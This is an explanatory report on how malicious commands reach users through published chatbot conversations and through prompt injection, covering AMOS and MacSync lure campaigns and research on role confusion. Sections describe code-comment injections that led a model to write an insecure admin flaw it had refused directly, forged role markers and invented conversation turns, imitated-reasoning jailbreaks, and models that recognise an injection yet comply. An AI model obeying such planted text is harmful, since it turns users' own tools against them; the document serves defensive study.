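# Prompt injection and poisoned shared conversations as ways to plant malicious code in chatbot answers

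## What counts as planting malicious code in a chatbot answer

People often ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for computer code, from one-line commands that tidy a disk to whole functions for a website. An attacker can try to get hostile code to run on someone else's machine by presenting it as a chatbot's advice. A malicious snippet is code, a command, a package name or a download link in a chatbot's answer that harms whoever uses it. Attackers can put one in front of a victim through prompt injection or a poisoned shared conversation, which are quite different methods, though their names are easy to confuse.

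Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* describes an attack that used a published chat. In December 2025 the security company investigated an infected Mac whose owner had searched Google for a way to clear disk space. Near the top of the results was a link to a conversation that an attacker had created and published on ChatGPT's own website. The owner followed its step-by-step advice and copied a command into Terminal, the Mac program for running text commands. The command installed an infostealer, which is malware that collects passwords, cookies, wallet files and similar data.

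An attacker can also plant instructions in shared code instead of a published chat. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) describes a developer who copies code from a forum or a shared repository into a project and asks an AI coding assistant to finish it. The copied code includes a comment, a note that has no effect when the program runs, in which an attacker has asked for something insecure. In one demonstration, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a direct request for code that lets users' input set administrator attributes, but wrote that code when the request appeared as a to-do comment in a file it was completing.

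The Mac owner read a web page, and their own chatbot played no part in the infection, so a more cautious model on their account would not have prevented it. In the developer's case, the assistant itself wrote the flaw in response to an innocent request, because the attacker's text was among the material it read before answering.

### How a chatbot puts an answer together

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that continues a stretch of text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model keeps no memory of a conversation between turns. OpenAI tells developers in its documentation that each request is independent, and that an application can carry on a conversation by resending the earlier messages with each new one. Some services now store the history for the developer, but the model still receives the earlier text at every turn, and OpenAI bills all of it as input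 each time.

A model's context is everything it receives before it answers, including system instructions, earlier turns, files, retrieved pages and the current request. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* traces how one question is handled. A user of VS Code, a code editor, asks its built-in assistant what a certain GitHub issue (a bug report or request attached to a project) says. The editor sends the model the question along with relevant files from the open project, some information about the user, and a description of every tool the model may call. The model responds with a request to fetch the issue. The editor fetches it, adds the text to the conversation and sends everything back, and this repeats until the model can answer. By then the context holds a good deal of text that the user never typed and perhaps never saw, some of it possibly from a stranger.

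A conversation can also become too long for the model to process in full. ChatGPT then cuts the history, keeping mainly the newest and most relevant parts. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public rulebook for its models, the user may not know which parts are still available to the model.

Each part of a model's context has a label, called a role, that identifies who wrote it. OpenAI lists five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages mostly from the person using it. Assistant messages are the model's earlier replies, and tool messages hold what a program returned, such as a web page. Roles also determine whose instructions take priority. System outranks developer and developer outranks user, while assistant messages, tool messages and text that a user quotes have no authority of their own. OpenAI revised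 the rulebook that sets this order on 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the order fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI warns that its models do not yet follow the rulebook completely.

The labels are weaker than they look. GitHub explains that VS Code keeps the messages separate when it sends them, but the service that receives them combines them into a single text before the model reads it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) likewise describes the input as one continuous stream divided by tags, and argues that models identify the speaker largely by how the text sounds.

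Even a correctly placed label does not show where a piece of text came from or who wrote it. If a developer pastes a stranger's code into a question, the stranger's words appear in a user message. Assistant messages can mislead in a similar way. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves instead of using Claude's actual replies. Munir and colleagues formalize the problem by splitting the context into D, which the developer wrote, and U, the untrusted material from elsewhere. The model draws its answer from a probability distribution π(· | D ∪ U), which depends on the two together. Unless some outside mechanism marks the boundary, a directive in U carries the same authority as one in D.

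### Injection, poisoning and publishing

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's context so that the model follows an attacker's instructions against the wishes of its user or operator. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) compares the flaw that allows this to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. In both attacks, instructions and data reach the program through the same channel, so an attacker who controls only the data can insert instructions.

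In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types instructions that override those of the application's operator. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as a web page, a file or a code comment. NIST notes that indirect injection in many cases harms the user, as with the developer and the forum code. Direct injection matters less here because few people would try to plant malware in their own answers. An attacker can still use it when preparing a chat for publication, because the attacker is then the user of that session.

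Context poisoning is a wider term that covers putting false or hostile material into the context, whether or not the attacker words it as an instruction. For example, an attacker could write a convincing help page that names their own malicious package as the standard tool for some job. A model that retrieves the page and passes on the recommendation has done what the user asked, but from a bad source. A filter that looks for commands aimed at the model would miss the page because it contains none.

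A shared chat is a copy of a conversation published at a public address on the chatbot company's own site. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, anyone with the link can currently open a chat shared from a personal account, and the copy doesn't change unless its creator updates it. Links are anonymous by default. A link can also show a single response without the rest of the conversation, so the reader may be unable to see what the creator asked for. A shared-chat lure is a shared chat made to show readers a malicious instruction, without attacking the reader's own assistant.

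Published accounts use the word "poisoned" for nearly all of these things. Huntress applies it to the chat that the Mac owner found and to the search results that led there. GitHub uses it for a user's own conversation after an indirect injection, and NIST uses it for tampering with training data or the model itself. A headline about a poisoned ChatGPT conversation could therefore refer to a chat the user found or to the user's own.

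### Four kinds of malicious snippet

The Mac owner received a short command that contains no malware itself, only an instruction to download it from the attacker's server and run it. In the case Huntress investigated, the attacker had also encoded the server's address, so the owner saw a string of meaningless characters. Someone who knows the command line would probably notice that the command runs an unseen script, but someone asking how to free up disk space very likely would not. The Mac offers little protection because Gatekeeper, its built-in check on new software, does not inspect one-line commands.

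ClickFix is security companies' name for a fraud that persuades people to paste and run a malicious command themselves. Microsoft (2025) describes the usual form, in which a fake error message or a "prove you are human" check tells the visitor to copy and run a command. Because a person launches the command, the attack can get past automated defences. Microsoft first saw the technique in email campaigns in spring 2024, and Microsoft (2026) was still reporting a Mac version in August 2026.

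Whether a shared-chat lure counts as ClickFix depends on how broadly the term is used. Huntress says its case is not ClickFix. TechRadar's *New MacOS malware exploits trusted AI and search tools* calls the two similar, except that the shared-chat victims were looking for help with a real problem. MITRE's *User Execution* (2025), an entry in a standard catalogue of attack methods, treats ClickFix as one strategy within "malicious copy and paste", a category that fits both. The disagreement is over the pretext. The broad meaning seems more useful, since the victim does the same thing either way.

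An import of a hostile package is harder to spot because it looks like any other import. Most programs use ready-made components, called packages, from public repositories, and name each one in a single line of code. Munir and colleagues cite a catalogue of 174 malicious packages that attackers used on three such repositories. A careful user could look up a package before installing it to see who has published it and for how long, but the chatbot's answer may contain no clue.

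Working code with an exploitable weakness is the hardest kind to notice. It does what the user asked and may well pass the user's tests, and the harm comes later, when somebody attacks the finished program. The administrator flaw in the DeepSeek demonstration is an example, because the application could behave normally for every honest visitor. Munir and colleagues cite user studies in which developers with AI assistants tended to write less secure code, often without realising it.

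A link to a malicious download is the most familiar of the four, and the one an ordinary user has the best chance of catching. The user can read the web address before clicking, and the browser or operating system may show a warning when the file arrives or opens, while a pasted command can avoid both of these checks.

### What has to go right for the attacker

Harm to the user depends on four conditions:

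1. The attacker's text reaches the page that the victim reads, or the context of the victim's model.
2. The model acts on it.
3. The answer carries harmful code.
4. The user runs the code or keeps it.

Munir and colleagues describe a similar chain for coding assistants, and they state that their experiments begin with the hostile comment already in the context. The success rate in such a test is weak evidence of how often the attack works from end to end. To use invented figures, if a hostile comment gets into one project in a hundred, the model writes the weakness nine times in ten, and half of the developers keep it, the attack succeeds in 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.5 of projects, or about one in 220, compared with a 90% success rate in the test.

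Acting on the text and producing harmful code are separate conditions because a model may follow the instruction without writing anything dangerous, or ignore the instruction and write harmful code through an unrelated mistake.

A shared-chat lure does not depend on the reader's model, which is not running while they read the chat. The attack succeeds if a reader opens the chat and is persuaded to run the command it shows. A model may well have written the text in the attacker's own session, but the attacker could try as often as necessary and publish only the attempt that worked. If the reader continues the chat, however, ChatGPT creates a separate, private conversation in the reader's account, as OpenAI explains. Since a model receives earlier turns as context, the attacker's text would presumably then be part of the context for the reader's conversation.

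The conditions also exclude some problems that look similar to the person who receives the code. A package name that the model invented by itself is an error with no attacker behind it. Someone could later publish hostile code under that name, but they would not have needed to put any text into the context. Insecure code written with no attacker present is a common problem with the model's ordinary quality. Munir and colleagues cite an earlier study that found weaknesses in roughly 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions in security-relevant scenarios. A model that an attacker altered in training, through what NIST calls data poisoning or model poisoning, can give bad answers to many users with nothing hostile in any of their contexts, so cleaning up the context would not fix it.

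## Shared chats that show readers a malicious command

On 5 December 2025, Huntress received an alert from a Mac infected with Atomic macOS Stealer (AMOS), a common infostealer. Its analysts traced the infection to a Google search and a page on chatgpt.com, rather than the phishing email or malicious installer they had expected. The attackers had put a matching page on the site of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and by February 2026 others were using Anthropic's claude.ai in much the same way.

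### From a search to a stolen password

The owner's search for "Clear disk space on macOS" had brought up two published conversations, one with ChatGPT and one with Grok. The owner opened the ChatGPT page, which had numbered steps, boxed code and assurances that the procedure "does not touch your personal data". Real advice about Mac maintenance often involves Terminal too, so the instruction to paste a command there would not have seemed odd.

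The command fetched a script that prompted for the "System Password". The prompt had no Apple branding and was not a real macOS dialogue box, but the owner entered the password. The script silently checked it, saved it in a hidden file and used it to run further commands with full administrator rights. The attack therefore required the owner to both paste the command and type the password, without which the script would have had much less control of the machine.

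The script then installed AMOS and another program that restarts it within a second if it stops. Besides the usual browser data and wallet files, AMOS takes the contents of Keychain, Apple's password store. It also looks for Ledger Wallet and Trezor Suite, two apps that manage hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, and replaces them with fakes that ask for the owner's recovery phrase. Anyone with that phrase can take the money, and the owner cannot reset the phrase as they could a password.

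Huntress repeated the search with other wordings, such as "free up storage on Mac", and again found malicious chats. It attributed their position to manipulation of Google's rankings. But Jonathan Semon, who co-wrote the Huntress report, told IT Brew (*With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help*) that the customer had clicked a sponsored result, and Google told the same outlet that it had suspended advertising accounts linked to the campaigns. Paid advertising therefore probably explains at least part of the chats' prominence. Ranking manipulation also remains possible, because search engines can index a shared chat once somebody posts its link on a forum or social network.

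Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025) describes a similar lure that reached readers through advertising. People who searched for "chatgpt atlas", OpenAI's new browser, could see a sponsored link at the top of the results with a chatgpt.com address and a title offering the Mac version. The link opened a shared chat written as a short installation guide, which told them to paste one line into Terminal and grant every permission the Mac requested. That line ran a script that repeatedly prompted for the system password until it was entered correctly, then installed AMOS and a backdoor, which lets an attacker control the computer remotely. Someone looking for a new browser already expects to install something, so this pretext needed even less explanation than the disk-space one.

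Nagar, Waugh and Ragazzi, of the security firm Kroll, investigated another AMOS infection that began with a Google ad for a ChatGPT chat, this time about fixing a Mac's sound. Security Affairs' *From Windows to macOS*, citing work by the security company Sophos, describes a December 2025 variation in which the shared chat sent readers to imitation GitHub pages that encouraged them to run the command. Sophos' *Fake AI real malware attackers impersonating AI brands* places this variation last in a progression across three campaigns, after the attackers had moved from fake download sites to ChatGPT's own site.

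### Who wrote the words on the page

Kaspersky says that the attackers used prompt engineering (carefully worded requests) to make ChatGPT produce the Atlas guide, and then cleaned up the earlier dialogue. In a statement on 15 December, Kaspersky (2025) described the published chat as "sanitized" so that only the installation steps remained. Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) gives the same explanation, but it was relaying other researchers' findings about the Atlas guide, so it is hardly independent confirmation. Kaspersky published neither the prompts nor the missing turns. Anyone could see that the finished chat contained a harmful command, but how the command got there is a reasonable inference.

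To test the idea, Nagar and colleagues asked for the prompt behind the sound-repair chat and got back "Follow this method to get your Mac sound working again". When they used that prompt, ChatGPT gave a safety message instead of the malicious steps. They also asked ChatGPT why it had given the original reply, and it said it would never normally do so. They concluded that ChatGPT had generated the instructions after the attacker got round its safeguards.

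The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. A model can use only the text in its context to explain a reply from someone else's session, so its explanation is a guess. The failed reproduction is more useful, since it suggests that an ordinary user with a silent Mac would not have received the command. But it doesn't show whether the attacker persuaded ChatGPT to write the guide or pasted the guide into an earlier turn and asked ChatGPT to repeat it, because the reproduction would have failed in both cases. The recovered prompt might hint at pasting, because "this method" refers to something that isn't in the prompt.

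The attackers must have supplied the server addresses in these chats' commands, because they controlled the servers and no model could have produced the addresses without being given them. The Huntress case suggests that they supplied much more of the text. The Grok chat had the same instructions, formatting and reassuring phrases as the ChatGPT version, and the only significant difference was a slight change in the encoded address. Two models from different companies are unlikely to have written matching guides independently. Either the attackers wrote the guide, or they got one model to write it and had the other repeat it.

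It is easy to get a chatbot to repeat text it is given. Moonlock's *Hackers are using shared Claude chats to drop malware* (2026) describes a test on Claude in May 2026, during a campaign that used a fake guide to installing Claude on a Mac. Moonlock, which makes Mac security software, opened an account under the name "Apple Support" and asked Claude to reproduce the text of a real lure word for word. Claude did so but added a scam warning about pasting commands into Terminal, and the site still created a public link. The attackers' version had no warning. Moonlock thinks they first gave Claude the instructions and told it to repeat them in response to a short cue, in which case the attackers wrote the text that appeared as Claude's reply.

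Semon also told IT Brew that some chatbots can display outside content within a conversation, and that an attacker might use this feature to load a web file and make it look like the chatbot's own answer. He described this as one plausible tactic, but Huntress' account of the December infection contains no direct evidence of it.

A similar case turned up five months later. *LLMShare* (Maharaj, 2026), a report from the browser-security company Push Security, describes a ChatGPT share that displayed a fake outage notice instead of a conversation. The notice contained an apology for high traffic and offered a desktop app as an alternative. It was a small web page written in HTML and CSS, which ChatGPT's code-display feature had rendered at a genuine chatgpt.com address. Readers could tell it was fake if they knew what the "Show code" and "Remix with ChatGPT" buttons at the top meant. The download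 button led to a convincing copy of OpenAI's download page on another domain, where Mac and Windows users could download a malicious program.

In Push Security's case, nothing was loaded from outside and the result didn't look like a chat, so it does not settle how the December chats came about. It does show that a page on a chatbot's site can contain nothing a reader would recognise as the chatbot's advice. Maharaj considers it more worrying than the earlier lures because a request to paste code into Terminal can raise suspicion, while a busy service that suggests its desktop app seems ordinary. Researchers suspected the payload was an infostealer but had not identified it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse Shared Content for ChatGPT Phishing Campaign*.

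In all these reports, the account holder decided what readers would see. It is not known whether the model wrote the December guides, polished them or only repeated them. In the disk-space chats, the model seems most likely to have repeated a prepared text, because the copies match.

### Advertising the lure

Claude can display a document or small app, which Anthropic calls an artifact, beside the conversation. A user can publish an artifact at a public address without the chat that produced it. Artifacts are not strictly shared chats, but they also let an attacker put a page of their own on a chatbot company's domain.

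AdGuard's *Claude-linked Google ads dupe macOS users into installing malware* is a first-hand account of such an attack in February 2026. AdGuard, an ad-blocking company, found Google ads on searches such as "brew macos", which refers to Homebrew, a popular tool for installing software on Macs. The ads led to a claude.ai artifact with installation instructions that closely followed the real ones, except that the command fetched malware. Homebrew's genuine instructions also tell people to paste a line that downloads a script and runs it at once, so a developer who had installed it before would have seen nothing new in the request. Many Homebrew users are developers, and their laptops often hold keys to a company's code and servers.

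The view counters on the two pages AdGuard identified totaled about 25,000. Hackread's *Google Ads and Claude AI Abused to Spread MacSync Malware via ClickFix* quotes Moonlock's researchers on an artifact with more than 15,600 views that month, which may be one of the same pages earlier on. None of these figures measures how many people ran the command.

The longest record of this kind of advertising is *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign*, by TrendAI, the research arm of the security company Trend Micro. It covers one operation from 8 April to 14 June 2026. TrendAI counted 106 malicious hostnames (website addresses) and divided the activity into six waves. At first the ads led to imitation download pages on GitLab Pages, a free web-hosting service, with names that suggested Claude, ChatGPT Codex, Perplexity or Mac repair tools. On 6 May the operators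 began moving to shared chats on claude.ai.

| Dates in 2026 | Traffic hits | Hostnames reported for the wave | Main destination |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 8–13 April | 753 | 18 | GitLab Pages |
| 14–21 April | 246 | 23 | GitLab Pages |
| 22–28 April | 652 | 28 | GitLab Pages |
| 29 April–5 May | 248 | 26 | GitLab Pages |
| 6–14 May | 294 | not given | claude.ai shared chats (289 hits) |
| 21 May–14 June | 337 | not given | claude.ai shared chats (all hits) |

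The 626 hits on shared chats, about a quarter of the total, measure exposure. A hit means that somebody's browser went to the page, and the visitor may have closed it straight away. Trend Micro calls the people behind the hits victims, and at one point people who fell for the scheme, but its figures don't support that because it reports no count of pasted commands or infected machines. The hits presumably also miss many visitors, since one security company sees only part of the internet's traffic, and the view counter on a single artifact in February showed over 20,000 views.

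Trend Micro found at least 45 shared-chat links in the first claude.ai wave and at least 61 in the second, with an average of about six hits per link in each. The busiest link received 55 hits. The operators seem to have treated each chat as disposable, so that losing one would do little harm to their campaign.

The chats posed as guides from "Apple Support" or a "Corda Team", and their commands installed MacSync, another infostealer for Macs. The loader that Trend Micro examined stopped without installing anything if it found a Russian keyboard layout. Zscaler's *ClaudeFix* reports Russian-language comments in the malware from a similar campaign of 12–19 June, and concludes that the malware's developers probably speak Russian.

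A shared Claude chat displayed the name of the person who shared it, and according to Zscaler, the attackers had probably set theirs to "Apple Support". The top corner of the page then read "Shared by Apple Support". Moonlock tested the feature and found no identity check to prevent this.

The attackers bought traffic through search ads, which took some care but not much technical skill. Zscaler saw 22 Google ad campaigns aimed at seven search terms, including "claude code", "claude mac" and a Chinese phrase for the Claude app. The ads that led to the fake outage page described by Push Security appeared for "chatgpt free" and for misspellings such as "chatgot". Maharaj had difficulty reproducing them, probably because the buyers had limited them to certain places or times. An investigator searching from the wrong country may not see such ads. In Trend Micro's data, Taiwan accounted for 30.5%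 of the hits, which suggests deliberate targeting, though local interest in AI tools could explain some of that share.

Checking the domain before clicking, as people are often told to do, catches many frauds but not an ad for a shared chat, because the domain is genuine. Security filters that rate websites by reputation have the same difficulty, because blocking chatgpt.com or claude.ai would also block legitimate users.

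### Removal, and the campaigns that followed

The companies mostly responded by removing individual pages and accounts. Google suspended the advertisers in the December case. OpenAI did not answer IT Brew's request for comment, and xAI replied only "Legacy Media Lies".

Anthropic's responses are better documented. AdGuard immediately reported one of the February artifacts it found, and the page came down 16 hours later, after roughly 21,000 visits. A similar page was still up when AdGuard published its account. In May, Moonlock found the fake installation chats still online five days after Berk Albayrak, a security engineer, publicly described the campaign. After Trend Micro notified Anthropic, the company banned the accounts responsible, disabled the malicious chats and said it was adding further protections against abuse of the sharing feature. The chats Zscaler had found were also gone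 after it contacted Anthropic.

These measures did not end the problem. Huntress' *How a Google Search for Claude Led to MacSync* describes a customer who clicked a sponsored result in July 2026, after the period Trend Micro studied, and followed the instructions in a claude.ai chat with the same Apple Support label. The customer ran the command before becoming suspicious and shutting the computer down, so this case has a confirmed victim, unlike the hits in the advertising data.

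According to Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface*, a second July campaign again used an artifact on claude.ai, this one a fake download page for the Claude desktop app that people found through Bing. The campaign reached more than 29 organisations. The download was SectopRAT, malware that gives an attacker remote access. The artifact was gone by 22 July, but incidents connected to the domain behind its download button continued through August. Removing the artifact had left the attackers' own site running, and other pages could presumably send people there.

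Campaigns reported since September have relied more on the attackers' own pages. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes difunden instaladores falsos de Claude para Mac a través de anuncios* (2026) describes an October finding by Push Security that a Google ad displayed Bing's domain but led to a fake Claude installer page. The page showed Anthropic's real installation command, but its copy button copied a different one. In November, ThreatRoundup's *Fake Claude Code and Homebrew Ads Hand Mac Developers a Malware Command* (2026) reported that the network-security company Cato Networks had found fake installer pages for Claude Code, Codex and Homebrew. The ads ran under the names of unrelated businesses, including a nutrition company. The attackers had probably hijacked these businesses' advertising accounts.

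In October, Playtech's *Hackerii folosesc versiuni false de ChatGPT și Claude pentru a fura parole* still listed shared chats among the methods of campaigns that imitate AI tools. It drew on data from Any.Run, a service where people examine suspicious files and links in an isolated computer. Any.Run counted 1,258 public analyses related to such campaigns between 15 April and 5 October, and at least 45% involved an explicit request to copy and run a command. These too are not infections, and the total does not separate shared chats from fake websites. Cybernews' *850+ fake ChatGPT ads on Google trick Windows users into installing malware* reports that attackers have also bought ads for custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users configure themselves. Visitors to a custom GPT talk to a live chatbot instead of reading a shared chat.

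### Whether the chatbot was poisoned

Malwarebytes calls the December pages "poisoned AI chats", and TechRadar goes further, attributing the infections partly to "GenAI response poisoning". TechRadar also says that Huntress replicated the results that other victims had seen. Huntress replicated the Google results. It did not report asking ChatGPT how to free up disk space and receiving a malicious command, though a reader could easily take TechRadar's phrase to mean that.

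The word fits in some ways. If Kaspersky is right about the Atlas guide, somebody manipulated ChatGPT into writing harmful instructions, which then reached other people. Readers also trusted the instructions largely because they appeared on a real ChatGPT page, with ChatGPT's address and familiar layout. Vladimir Gursky, a malware analyst at Kaspersky, attributed the campaign's success to that familiar setting and the simplicity of a single command, and said it involved no sophisticated exploit.

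Nobody attacked the reader's assistant, and a reader without a ChatGPT account could have fallen for the shared chat just as easily. In the attacker's session, the model gave the attacker the answer they wanted. That may be a failure of the model's safeguards, but it differs from prompt injection against a user.

AdGuard's account gives the strongest evidence that the attackers could replace the chatbot with another service. On 13 February, two days after AdGuard began monitoring the campaign, it saw the same tactic on a public page of the note-taking service Evernote. Hackread describes another version on the blogging site Medium. Neither page needed a chatbot to write or display it. The attackers needed a trusted domain that would publish their text, and chatbot companies were among several that offered one.

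The pages also partly disclosed what they were. Above the Atlas guide was the notice "This is a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT & anonymous". Kaspersky thinks a careful visitor would have understood from this that the guide was a stranger's chat, but the notice helps only visitors who know that a stranger can control what ChatGPT appears to have said. It also lacks the warning about commands that Semon suggested the companies add. Claude's artifacts had a disclaimer too, but AdGuard found it small and barely visible on a computer and missing on a phone. The notices are evidence against the claim that the companies presented these pages as their own advice, but they gave visitors little protection.

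The Atlas victims could have checked the guide with ChatGPT. When Kaspersky asked it whether a user should follow the guide's instructions, ChatGPT answered that doing so was not safe. Kaspersky recommends this check to anyone who meets an unfamiliar command and says ChatGPT usually handles it fairly well, although it gives one example and no success rate. It is better to ask in a new conversation, because continuing the shared chat would include the attacker's text. ChatGPT's answer and Kroll's failed attempt to reproduce the sound-repair advice make it unlikely that ChatGPT was giving these commands to everyone who asked for help. The word "poisoned" fits the page and perhaps the search results, but not the reader's chatbot.

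## Why a model obeys text its user did not write

The shared-chat lures targeted people, but to make a victim's own chatbot produce a malicious snippet, an attacker must get the model to act on text that neither its user nor its operator wrote. Developers try to prevent this with a ranking of roles that gives retrieved pages and files no authority of their own.

*On Task, Off Track* (2026) states that retrieved text may supply facts and even guidance on how to do the task, but an instruction in it cannot authorise a departure from the task. If a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an order to upload a private file, the model may mention the order in its summary but should not upload the file.

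Early chatbots had no such ranking. Developers had trained them to follow instructions but not to choose between instructions from different sources, which made injection fairly easy, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026). Developers now train models to follow the ranking. Some attackers try to persuade a model to ignore it, for instance with a made-up scenario. Role spoofing instead makes the attacker's text look as if it came from a higher role. If the model mistakes that text for the user's, its training helps the attacker, because it has been trained to follow the user's instructions.

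The application can also cause the mistake. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks in which the application puts untrusted text in a higher role when it assembles the context. Because the text is already mislabeled when the model reads it, closer attention to labels would not help.

### How a model works out who is speaking

Ye and colleagues argue that injections succeed because models misjudge who wrote the text. A model might resist a hidden order because it perceives the order as part of a web page, or because the order resembles attacks from its training. Only perceiving the source would protect it against an attack with unfamiliar wording, but the researchers think current models rely mostly on the resemblance to earlier attacks.

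To test this, they needed a way to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text. They took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five different role tags: system, user, assistant, tool, and the private reasoning that many models write before they answer. As a model reads, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called its internal state. Ye and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that weighs and adds up those numbers, to predict which tag surrounded the token. The passages were identical under every tag, so the probe could learn only what the tags did to the internal state. For a token t with internal state hₜ, one of the probe's outputs is

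Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

This is the probability, according to the probe, that the model represents the token as the user's words. The other roles have matching scores.

The researchers then applied the probe to text whose style and tag disagreed. In a short conversation about gardening, the model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was inside user tags. They ran a similar test on 200 real conversations with four models, this time putting users' messages inside tool tags, as happens when a web page contains a fake user request. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%. It would have fallen to about zero if the tags had determined the score, so the style of the text outweighed its tag.

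The misjudgement also affected behaviour. In one attack, the researchers accompanied a forbidden request with text that imitated the model's private reasoning and argued for compliance. This succeeded in about 60% of attempts across six OpenAI models, compared with 0–4% for the requests alone. Absurd arguments worked almost as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the models treated the text as a conclusion they had already reached. When another model rewrote the text to keep the argument but remove the imitated style, success fell from 61% to 10%. Rewriting changes more than style, but the loss of the imitated style is the most plausible explanation for such a large drop.

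In a further experiment with an ordinary injection, an agent (a model that can take actions with tools) had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a secret file. The researchers kept the command the same but varied the text around it, using 212 templates. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Templates that stated that the command came from the user made up 24% of all templates but all of the top 5% by Userness.

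This second result is a correlation, and a persuasive template might raise both Userness and compliance for separate reasons. That explanation is less likely because the relationship also held among templates that claimed the same role. The probed models were also fairly small, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) later adapted the probe to two newer models and tested a similar score as a sign of injection. The score's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That test was exploratory and measured resemblance to system text rather than user text, so it does not directly replicate the earlier work, but it suggests that role scores alone may be a fairly rough guide to injection on other models.

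### Models that recognise an attack and comply

A rival explanation is that the model correctly identifies where the text came from and follows the instructions in it anyway. If so, helping the model distinguish roles more accurately would not be enough, because the failure happens later, when the model selects a response.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence for this view in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They trained probes on eight models to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injection, based on the model's internal state just before it began its reply. The probes scored 0.934 to 0.979 on attacks, tasks and system instructions that were not in their training data. But a model with a readable signal could still be vulnerable. The probe worked slightly better on Qwen3-8B than on GLM-5.2, but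 attacks succeeded in 24.1% of Qwen3-8B's runs that contained an injection, compared with only 0.4% of GLM-5.2's.

They also used GPT-5.4 to examine Qwen3-8B's written reasoning at 634 points where the probe had correctly detected an injection. In 47.0% of these cases, the reasoning mentioned the risk but the model still responded unsafely. In 30.9% the reasoning never mentioned the risk, and in 22.1% it mentioned the risk and the model responded safely.

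So a model can detect an attack without resisting it. But these probes predicted only whether an injection was present, not which author the model attributed it to. A model could represent an order as suspicious and still attribute it to the user. The audit also covered only one small model in two of the hardest test settings.

An intervention by the same team is similarly ambiguous. When the probe detected an injection, they added a short warning to the start of the model's reasoning, and the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B fell from 47.2% to 2.9%. Perhaps the model already had the information and needed a reminder to use it. But adding the warning at every turn, without the probe, worked almost as well (3.6%), so the warning may have supplied information the model had not inferred.

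Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, tried to find the point at which a model becomes committed to complying. They made small open models act as a company's customer-service agent and sent them messages meant to override that role. A model processes text through a series of layers. Qwen3-4B has 36, and at every layer a probe could distinguish attacks from harmless questions with at least 80% accuracy. In runs where the model had complied, the researchers then replaced its internal state at one layer with the average state from runs where it had resisted. This had little effect before layer 19, but at layer 24 it turned about nine in ten compliant runs into refusals.

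The early signal may not amount to recognition, although this looks like early recognition followed by a late decision. A detector at the first layer caught only 13.3% of attacks that had digits in place of some letters, so it was probably reacting to familiar spellings. The attacks were also in the user's message and correctly labeled, so the model had no false information about their source. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) points out that swapping a whole internal state transfers more than role information. When Wen and colleagues applied the method to their main set of indirect injections, the replacement worked no better than a random one (43.3% for each). It did much better in a small pilot that used internal states from direct attacks.

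Both explanations share a more general weakness. Probes show what information is present in a model, but not whether the model uses it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) used probes to predict the outcome of conflicts between system and user instructions with 93–97% accuracy in three models, but equally accurate probes pointed in different directions inside the model.

The two explanations can both be true. Removing the imitated style made a clear difference in Ye and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that models sometimes misidentify the source of text. But Qwen3-8B often identified the risk in its reasoning and still failed to act on it, which confusion alone would not explain. Role confusion probably causes many successful injections, but a model without it could still comply with some.

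### Earlier turns that the model cannot verify

Conversation history creates a similar problem because the model receives only the copy of earlier turns that the application sends back. If someone has altered a stored assistant turn, the altered text arrives under a genuine assistant label, and the model has no original to compare it with. The model treats assistant messages as its own earlier output and continues from them.

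An attacker may be able to fake earlier turns without access to the stored history. Research on this goes back mainly to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which considers a user who can type into a chat page but cannot edit earlier turns. The user writes a new message containing an invented exchange, laid out like a transcript. The model interprets the layout loosely rather than by strict rules, so it can mistake the invented exchange for a real one.

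To measure this, the researchers gave a model one real exchange, put an invented one in the next message and asked the model to repeat its last reply. They counted the attack as successful if the answer contained more than half of the invented reply's tokens and less than half of the real one's. They also used invented histories to get disallowed answers, for example by making it appear that the model had already agreed to help. Success rates reached 97% on ChatGPT and 86% on Llama-3, in versions that are now old. The attacker in this study was the user, so this was direct injection.

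*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested forged turns placed in text that an agent retrieves and that a third party could have written. The attack surrounds a malicious instruction with imitations of the markers that separate roles in the model's input. In the Slack, travel-booking and banking settings of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, the average success rate across six open models rose from 5.18% for a plain-text injection to 32.05% with the forged markers. Rates for individual models ranged from 17.2% for Llama 4 to 54.8% for Qwen3.

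That average is for a single instruction with forged markers, not a forged conversation. Chang and colleagues separately tested an invented seven-turn dialogue in which the assistant agrees to the attacker's request. On AgentDojo, the dialogue succeeded about 20% of the time as plain text and 39% with forged markers. The marked dialogue was not always more effective than the single marked instruction. Kimi-K2 followed the instruction in 29.3% of attempts but the dialogue in only 13.9%.

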